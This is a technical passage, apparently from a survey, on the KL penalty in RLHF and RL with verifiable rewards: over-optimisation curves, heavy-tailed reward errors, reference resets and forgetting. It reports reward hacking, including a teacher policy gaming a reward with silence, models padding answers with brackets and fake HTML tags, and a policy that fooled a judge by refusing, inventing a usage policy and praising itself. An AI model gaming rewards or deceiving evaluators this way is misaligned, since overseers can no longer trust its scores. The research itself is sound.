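The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. They expect the RL formula to fail very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

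Setting the derivative of the RL formula to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,d$. The shape of each curve around its peak is then the same for any $a$ and $b$:

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, RL | Share of peak gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

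An RL policy that reaches 7.4 times the best KL has lost everything it gained. The KL values in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because RL used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed nearly constant for RL. Because $b$ is in the exponent, a small drop in it has a large effect. If $a=1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to $1/3$ moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.5. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, and training on the same data for four passes made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected: a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the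 same KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, and that later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues compared runs without a KL penalty to runs with penalties of several strengths. At a given KL from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalised policy had a higher proxy score, so the gap between its proxy and gold scores was wider. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done.

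This agrees with the idealised calculation, in which unpenalised training passes through the same tilted distributions that a penalty would settle on. The penalty is still useful because it makes a run settle even if nobody stops it. But someone has to choose $\beta$ without seeing the true reward. The fitted curve suggests that it is safer to set $\beta$ too high than too low, because stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the gain, while overshooting to four times the best KL loses 39%.

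Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping also restrained the policy in every run, and they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

### What a small KL can guarantee

Suppose the reference writes a certain text once in a billion samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. A policy that writes this text 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains 10 in average reward. Its KL divergence is

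$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\log 0.99\approx 0.15\ \text{nats}.$$

Suppose another text has a reference probability of $10^{-18}$ and a reward of a million. Writing it once in 100,000 samples also raises the average reward by 10, but adds only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the text's rarity, while the gain grows in proportion to the reward. If errors in the reward keep getting larger as texts get rarer, a policy can collect a large false reward while staying very close to the reference.

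Whether this can happen depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare under the reference. The tail is light if the probability of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as in a normal distribution, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. The tail in the example is heavy, because a thousandfold increase in reward makes the text only a billion times rarer.

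The algebra of the tilted distribution gives a general bound. No policy can score above $\beta\log Z$ on the KL-regularised objective, and this remains true if the error $X$ takes the place of the reward. So for any positive number $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\le c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+c\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{X/c}\big].$$

For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best choice of $c$ limits the rise in average error to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is 0.55 at a KL of 0.15 nats and 0.024 at 0.0003 nats. For a heavy-tailed error, the last term is infinite for every $c$, so the bound doesn't limit the rise.

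Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target reward and any KL bound, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that bound. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies can be no better than the reference in the limit. They also prove that if the reward's error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises true quality without limit.

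They then tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens did too, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were normal.

Since sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only texts whose rewards rank in the top 1 in 600,000 of the reference's output, which would raise the average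 reward far more.

These tests measured the reward, not its error, and no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A bad policy can also exist without training finding it, since a run that starts from the reference would need about a billion samples to produce the text in the first example once. Training could more easily follow a path of gradually stranger texts with gradually higher rewards.

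If reward models have light tails, heavy tails can't easily explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Texts within one standard deviation of average quality receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet 99.8% of the texts that score above 4 are mediocre ones whose scores were inflated by the error, and this share grows as the threshold rises. A reward model that is least accurate on a large class of ordinary texts could therefore mislead training even at a moderate KL.

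### When the reference only imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem. The reference is usually a model trained to predict what people would do, and a policy can stay close to that model without acting as people would.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but a model that predicts them gives it a probability of 1%. The model still imitates them well, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\|\text{model})$ is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\|\text{people})$ is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that the people never take. Training on human text keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\|\text{model})$ small but doesn't limit $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\|\text{people})$.

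Their main theorem concerns new situations. The reference is an ideal predictor that averages over all computer programs and gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a second program can copy it exactly until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximise reward. The extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits. Until the event occurs, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data favours the first over the second. When the event occurs, programs of the second kind still hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. A policy that follows them therefore has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, that is 21 nats.

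More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they assume based on earlier work.

The researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference and part of the environment. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because either the policy never improved or it found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget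 of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1, so a long exchange of silences earned a high total reward. Almost all the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added very little. The teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

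GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%. Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that many real conversations. The 10-nat policy had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from the original model of that behaviour.

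The experiment confirms that a policy can make a lasting change in its behaviour while incurring a large KL penalty only once, early on. In longer conversations, the share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats of KL and rose with 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average KL per token could miss such a change. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment is weaker support for the theorem's general claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence was simple for reasons specific to this reward.

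### Tests of the penalty in 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with current models. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which supplied the true scores, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its judgements. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every run showed similar reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited flaws in the reward. The training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's fell.

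Even the largest penalty weight in the sweep may have been too small to keep the policy close to the reference. If GRPO's rescaled rewards were normally distributed under the reference, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it would be $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats, which is 50 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 5,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The sweep shows that commonly used penalties didn't help, but leaves open whether a much stronger one would have.

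Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found more benefit. They tuned the strength of each method separately and tested three kinds of reward on Qwen2.5 models. For chat, they trained a reward model on GPT-4.1-nano's preferences and used GPT-4.1-nano to judge the final answers. For school maths problems, the reward came from either a rule that checks the answer and its format or a small language model acting as judge. The table gives win rates against reference answers for chat and accuracy for maths, in per cent.

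| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths with rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths with rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths with judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths with judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

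The penalty helped most when the policy could exploit the judge. Without a penalty, the models learned to write surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score even though the judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The rule-based reward offered less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. On chat, the KL penalty beat unpenalised training even though the researchers stopped every run early, so it gave a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

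Gradient regularisation adds a different penalty, on the squared size of the reward's gradient. It favours policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to be at narrow peaks in the reward. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and neither assumption holds for text. Ackermann and colleagues concede that the method could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong.

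Resetting the reference to the current policy at intervals also helped, raising the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets have the same optimum as a smaller $\beta$, but no single value of $\beta$ matched the result. The optimum alone therefore doesn't determine how much a policy exploits the reward.

### Exploits that a program accepts

Programs that check answers can have flaws too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker also scored every answer. With one over-generous checker, the policy ended every run with a lower true reward than a policy trained on exact rewards. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty.

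If a checker gives a reward of 1 to both correct answers and exploits, the tilted distribution keeps the two in the same proportion as in the reference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL limit guarantees few exploits only when the limit is small and the reference rarely exploits the checker. A policy that uses an exploit half the time must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least 2.8 nats if the reference uses that exploit 0.1% of the time, but only 0.5 nats if the reference uses it 10% of the time.

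*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured a case in which preserving the reference's frequencies did harm. With a weak penalty, training happened to push the share of exploits among accepted answers about 10 percentage points below the share that filtering the reference's output would give. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought the share back up to the filtered level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over 10 runs. Under other settings, training without such a penalty raised exploits from 5% of accepted answers to all of them, so keeping the reference's mixture would have been much better there.

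### Repairing the reward, or changing the divergence

The gold-model curves suggest that a more accurate reward model delays the decline, but a capable policy can still find errors to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82% of decisions, with a strong one that agreed on 92%. The strong judge reduced exploitation, but the panel still rejected a noticeable fraction of the points that judge newly awarded.

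When Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason before scoring, the gold judge now gave the resulting policies very high scores, but the Llama policy had earned them by deception. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. An automated "gold" score is therefore a doubtful substitute for human judgement once a policy is good enough at misleading judges.

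Fresh labels address errors in the reward model itself, because people can mark down an exploit once they see it. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model $k$ times during training. If the constants stay the same and distances in $d$ add up, the gain in true reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where true reward peaks in a single run, four rounds would multiply the gain by 2.4. They didn't test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

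Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate part of that work. During training, a language model reads recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge applies them to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already found, presumably because new ones kept appearing.

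Another proposal is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This removes errors that only some of the models make, but not errors they all share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many.

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe. If the error lies between 0 and 1, no policy can raise the average error by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, although at 2 nats that limit already reaches 1, the full range of the error. A bound can also distort the task. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

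Other divergences put a different price on rare texts. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a single text:

| Penalty | Reference probability $10^{-9}$ | Reference probability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.15 | infinite |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total variation (the share of probability moved) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared | 100,000 | infinite |

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation is worse than limiting KL. A total variation limit makes only the actions that maximise the flawed reward more likely, even if the reference perfectly copies trusted people. The forward KL also barely penalises new behaviour, which is a reason for concern about training programs that accidentally apply a forward penalty.

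The chi-squared divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference. It limits the gain from error to $\sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their variance is finite. But a chi-squared penalty also discourages good texts that are rare under the reference. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, raising that to one in two gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000.

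Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the reference policy with a different imitator of trusted people. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of those people, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least its KL divergence from the people themselves, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

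## Is the penalty still needed when a program checks the answer?

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy near text that their reward model could score accurately. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't need this protection because, apart from flaws that a policy can exploit, it is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text. The penalty also kept the text coherent. A checker helps with this too, since gibberish seldom ends in a correct answer, but it usually checks only the answer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-Zero* that reasoning trained this way often became repetitive and hard to read. Besides any help with diversity, the main remaining reasons to keep a penalty are to stabilise training and to preserve abilities that the training doesn't cover.

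### The case for dropping it

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO. They argue that a rule-based checker removes the worry that the reward will be unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation. The penalty requires a second model to process every sampled text. At two bytes per parameter, a second 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Liu, Chen and colleagues set $\beta=0$ throughout, so their score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 doesn't measure the penalty's effect.

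Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *DAPO* for a different reason. They consider it unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can end up far from where it started. Their system raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. They list the gain from each of their other changes, such as looser clipping and skipping prompts on which every answer succeeds or every answer fails, but they don't report the separate effect of removing the penalty.

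The optimal policy for a 0/1 reward doesn't have to be far from the reference. Its KL divergence is at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. For a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, that is 13.8 nats, a penalty of only 0.014 at $\beta=0.001$. But a real network can't pick out the successful texts so precisely, and training changes much else about how it writes. If its answers are 8,000 tokens long and differ from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, the total is 800 nats and the penalty is 0.8, nearly the whole reward. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards at least halves these penalties relative to the reward.) The argument in *DAPO* is therefore about what networks do in practice, and it gets stronger as answers get longer.

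In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a KL term on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training without one gave the best benchmark scores and the most growth in answer length. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a KL term, and it beat DeepSeek's model trained from the same starting point, in a tenth of the steps. They made only one policy update on each batch of texts, so the samples always came from the current policy. Their results therefore don't show whether the penalty can be dropped in asynchronous training, where Shah and colleagues found that it helped.

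### What other comparisons found

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In the second stage of training, a penalty with $\beta=0.001$ pulled the policy back toward the reference model until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, notes that the model's AIME 2024 score also stopped improving. The Skywork team used $\beta=0$ for its released models.

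The objective $J$ doesn't explain this result well. At $\beta=0.001$, a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference lowers $J$ by only 0.01, so a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would still raise $J$. The Skywork team used $k_3$ in the loss, which doesn't follow the gradient of $J$, and this may partly explain the result.

Results on other tasks vary. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) to interpret satellite images, and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) to answer spatial questions. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following.

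| Task | β compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics code | 0 and 0.001 | Reward stopped rising with the penalty |
| Satellite images | 0.001 and 0.04 | 0.001 scored higher on three of four measures |
| Spatial questions | 0 and 0.0001 | Training easily collapsed at 0 |
| NVIDIA's five domains | 0 and 0.0001 | The penalty slowed the loss of entropy |

*Kevin* added the penalty because its model was producing repetitive nonsense, but later got stable training by strictly limiting the size of each gradient update instead. In the satellite experiment, the larger penalty seemed to make training unstable, and for about 200 steps the model wrote very long, often meaningless answers. The differences in score were small, at most 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 worked better than 0.001 on mathematics.

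These coefficients are much smaller than the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. Even so, a correctly computed penalty with a very small coefficient can discourage gibberish while allowing a large change in style. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001 and an answer has 1,000 tokens. Ordinary drift of 0.1 nats per token reduces the reward by only 0.01. If the answer is a string of random tokens, each 10 nats less likely under the reference than under the policy, the penalty is 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

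### Which stage of training needs it?

*Scaling Up RL* argues that a penalty is less useful for a base model, one that has only been pretrained, because the model must change a lot to learn to reason. NVIDIA's model could already write coherent reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and its developers think this made the penalty worth keeping. The Skywork result doesn't fit this explanation, because that model had also learned to reason beforehand.

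Tang and colleagues did almost the reverse in 2026 with a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group. They kept a penalty in the first stage, which trained the base model directly, to stabilise training and stop the policy from drifting too far from the reference. They then selected the shortest correct answers, trimmed redundant passages and trained the base model to imitate the results. When they resumed reinforcement learning, they dropped the penalty because the model now had a strong starting point and they thought a penalty would restrict exploration. They also made other changes to the second stage, including how the loss weights long answers, so its success can't be attributed to removing the penalty alone.

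*KairosVL* (2026) tested this kind of schedule more directly. The model learned to recognise patterns in time series in a first round of training and to reason about them in a second. The researchers compared using the penalty in both rounds, in neither and in only the first, and concluded that using it in only the first gave the best reasoning performance.

The size of the model may matter as well. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with and without a penalty in GRPO's loss. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was:

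| Model size | No penalty | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | 59.1% | 68.3% |
| 30 billion | 64.6% | 61.8% |

The penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model a great deal and slightly hurt the largest one. The paper's error estimates come from resampling answers, so they don't cover any differences between repeated training runs.

These reports share no standard penalty strength. DeepSeek used a corrected penalty for its V3.2 model, and its report recommends different strengths for different domains, noting that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's parameters.

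### Resetting the reference

Even a weak penalty can become restrictive in a long run, as the policy moves further from a fixed reference. One remedy is to stop at intervals and make the current policy the new reference. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the tilts multiply, as in the earlier case of two rounds. After $K$ rounds,

$$\pi_K(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{K r(y')/\beta}}.$$

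This is the policy that a single round would reach with $\beta/K$. If the rounds use different coefficients, their reciprocals add up. Here are four rounds at $\beta=1$ for the four texts with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2:

| Round | Ax | Ay | Bx | By | KL from this round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.379 | 0.139 | 0.343 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.268 | 0.036 | 0.660 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
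| 3 | 0.006 | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.859 | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.04 | 2.02 |

The fourth row is the policy for $\beta=0.25$. The KL divergences of the individual rounds add up to only 0.69 nats, but the final policy is 2.02 nats from the original. A developer who resets the reference and monitors only the current penalty will therefore underestimate how far the model has moved.

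Resets can make a large difference on hard problems. At $\beta=0.1$, one round raises a success rate of one in a million to 2%, and a second raises it to 99.8%, provided training finds the successes.

NVIDIA's method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), combines resets with a penalty of $\beta=0.0001$. When the researchers continued their first run unchanged, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. In other cases progress stalled and the KL divergence jumped. They then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state (its running averages of past gradients). Training improved again, and they repeated this several times over eight runs. The final model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

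The formula for $\pi_K$ can't explain why these resets helped. At $\beta=0.0001$, a single round trained to its optimum would already multiply the odds of success by $e^{10{,}000}$, so dividing $\beta$ by the number of rounds would change almost nothing. The benefit must come from the path training takes. A reset removes whatever pull the penalty has built up. Clearing the optimiser's state may also help by itself, and *Scaling Up RL* doesn't separate the two effects. At some resets, the researchers also added new data, changed the reward or sampled more answers per prompt.

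### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of resetting the reference abruptly, Zhang and Ba move it gradually. Their method, EMA Policy Gradient, makes the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

With $\eta=0.99$, each update moves the reference 1% of the way to the current policy. Updates happen every ten training steps, so if the policy did not change, the reference would take about 690 steps to cover half the distance.

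They analyse a simplified case in which the reward gradient $g$ stays constant and the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate and $\lambda$ the curvature of the KL divergence in one direction, which measures how quickly it grows there. If the reference moves at every step, its distance behind the policy settles at

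$$\frac{\alpha g}{(1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

The policy therefore moves at a fraction $(1-\eta)/\big((1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda\big)$ of its unpenalised speed. With a fixed reference, $\eta$ is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops where the penalty balances the reward. With $\eta=0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda=0.01$, it keeps moving at half speed. The penalty slows movement most in directions where small parameter changes alter the text a lot. Real training uses an optimiser that rescales gradients, so these formulas describe the mechanism better than they predict its strength.

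Zhang and Ba tested the moving reference on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with $\beta=0.001$:

| Test | Before training | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 29.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6% | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| Average of all six tests | 43.0% | 50.3% | 52.8% |

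The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose too. On questions that required a search engine, the moving reference alone raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. The larger gains on those questions came from better estimates of the KL divergence.

A moving reference restrains the policy less than a fixed one at the same $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference might have produced part of the improvement. However, Ackermann and colleagues found that no single $\beta$ matched the results of periodic resets, although they used a learned reward.

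### Exploration at a few decisive tokens

Most tokens in a solution hardly affect whether it succeeds, but a few can decide the outcome. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied these critical tokens in a small language model that had learned to add numbers and then had to add longer ones. They argue that a uniform penalty discourages exploration at these tokens, where the model needs to try something new. They therefore weight the penalty at each token by how confident the reference model is there, which gives the policy more freedom to explore where the reference is unsure while still protecting what the model has already learned. This made reinforcement learning more efficient on the addition task.

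A simple calculation suggests that the penalty at a single token is seldom a serious obstacle. Suppose the reference chooses the decisive token 1% of the time, and success depends entirely on that choice. The gradient on the token's log-odds is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\left[1-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)\right].$$

The penalty has no effect at the start, because the policy and the reference agree. When the probability reaches 50%, a penalty with $\beta=0.04$ reduces the gradient by 18%, and one with $\beta=0.001$ reduces it by 0.5%. The larger obstacle is that only 1% of the early samples earn a reward. A strong penalty could still matter if a solution needed many such changes, or if noise in the KL estimate obscured the weak reward signal.

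The remedy also relies on the reference model being unsure at the critical tokens. If the reference is confidently wrong there, the penalty stays at full strength where the policy most needs to change. The experiment used a small model on a single arithmetic task, so it is only weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### What the model forgets

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, and one might expect a KL penalty to limit the damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning limits this forgetting fairly well even without a penalty. On language-model and robotics tasks, it caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both methods reached similar performance on the new task.

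The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the starting model, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification problem, forgetting plotted against this divergence lay close to a single curve for both methods. The researchers could also construct the supervised labels that solved this problem with the smallest possible KL divergence, and a model trained on them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it usually stays closer to the starting model.

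On-policy training keeps the model close to where it started because it can reinforce only what the model already produces, whereas supervised training pushes the model towards whatever is in the dataset, even text the model would rarely produce. For 0/1 rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions a policy gradient leads to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

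The four texts show how well this holds under less ideal conditions. Suppose Ay and By are the correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Any policy that succeeds 99% of the time must have a KL divergence of at least 0.86 nats from the reference. Exact policy-gradient training with a separate logit for each text reaches that success rate at 1.08 nats, which is above the minimum because the policy increasingly favours Ay, the more common answer. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only By would end at 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore ends much closer to the minimum than this supervised run, and a small penalty could in principle correct the remaining difference.

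It is less clear that a penalty on the training prompts protects abilities on other tasks. Two models can give identical answers to every training prompt, and so have the same KL divergence there, yet differ completely on other prompts. The relation in *RL's Razor* describes how networks usually change, and a penalty that alters training could weaken it. Li and colleagues' results point to this problem. After training on database queries, their model with a reverse KL penalty solved fewer mathematics problems, when given several attempts at each, than the GRPO model trained without a penalty. To protect mathematical ability, a developer could include mathematics prompts in the penalty or mix other text into the training, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT.
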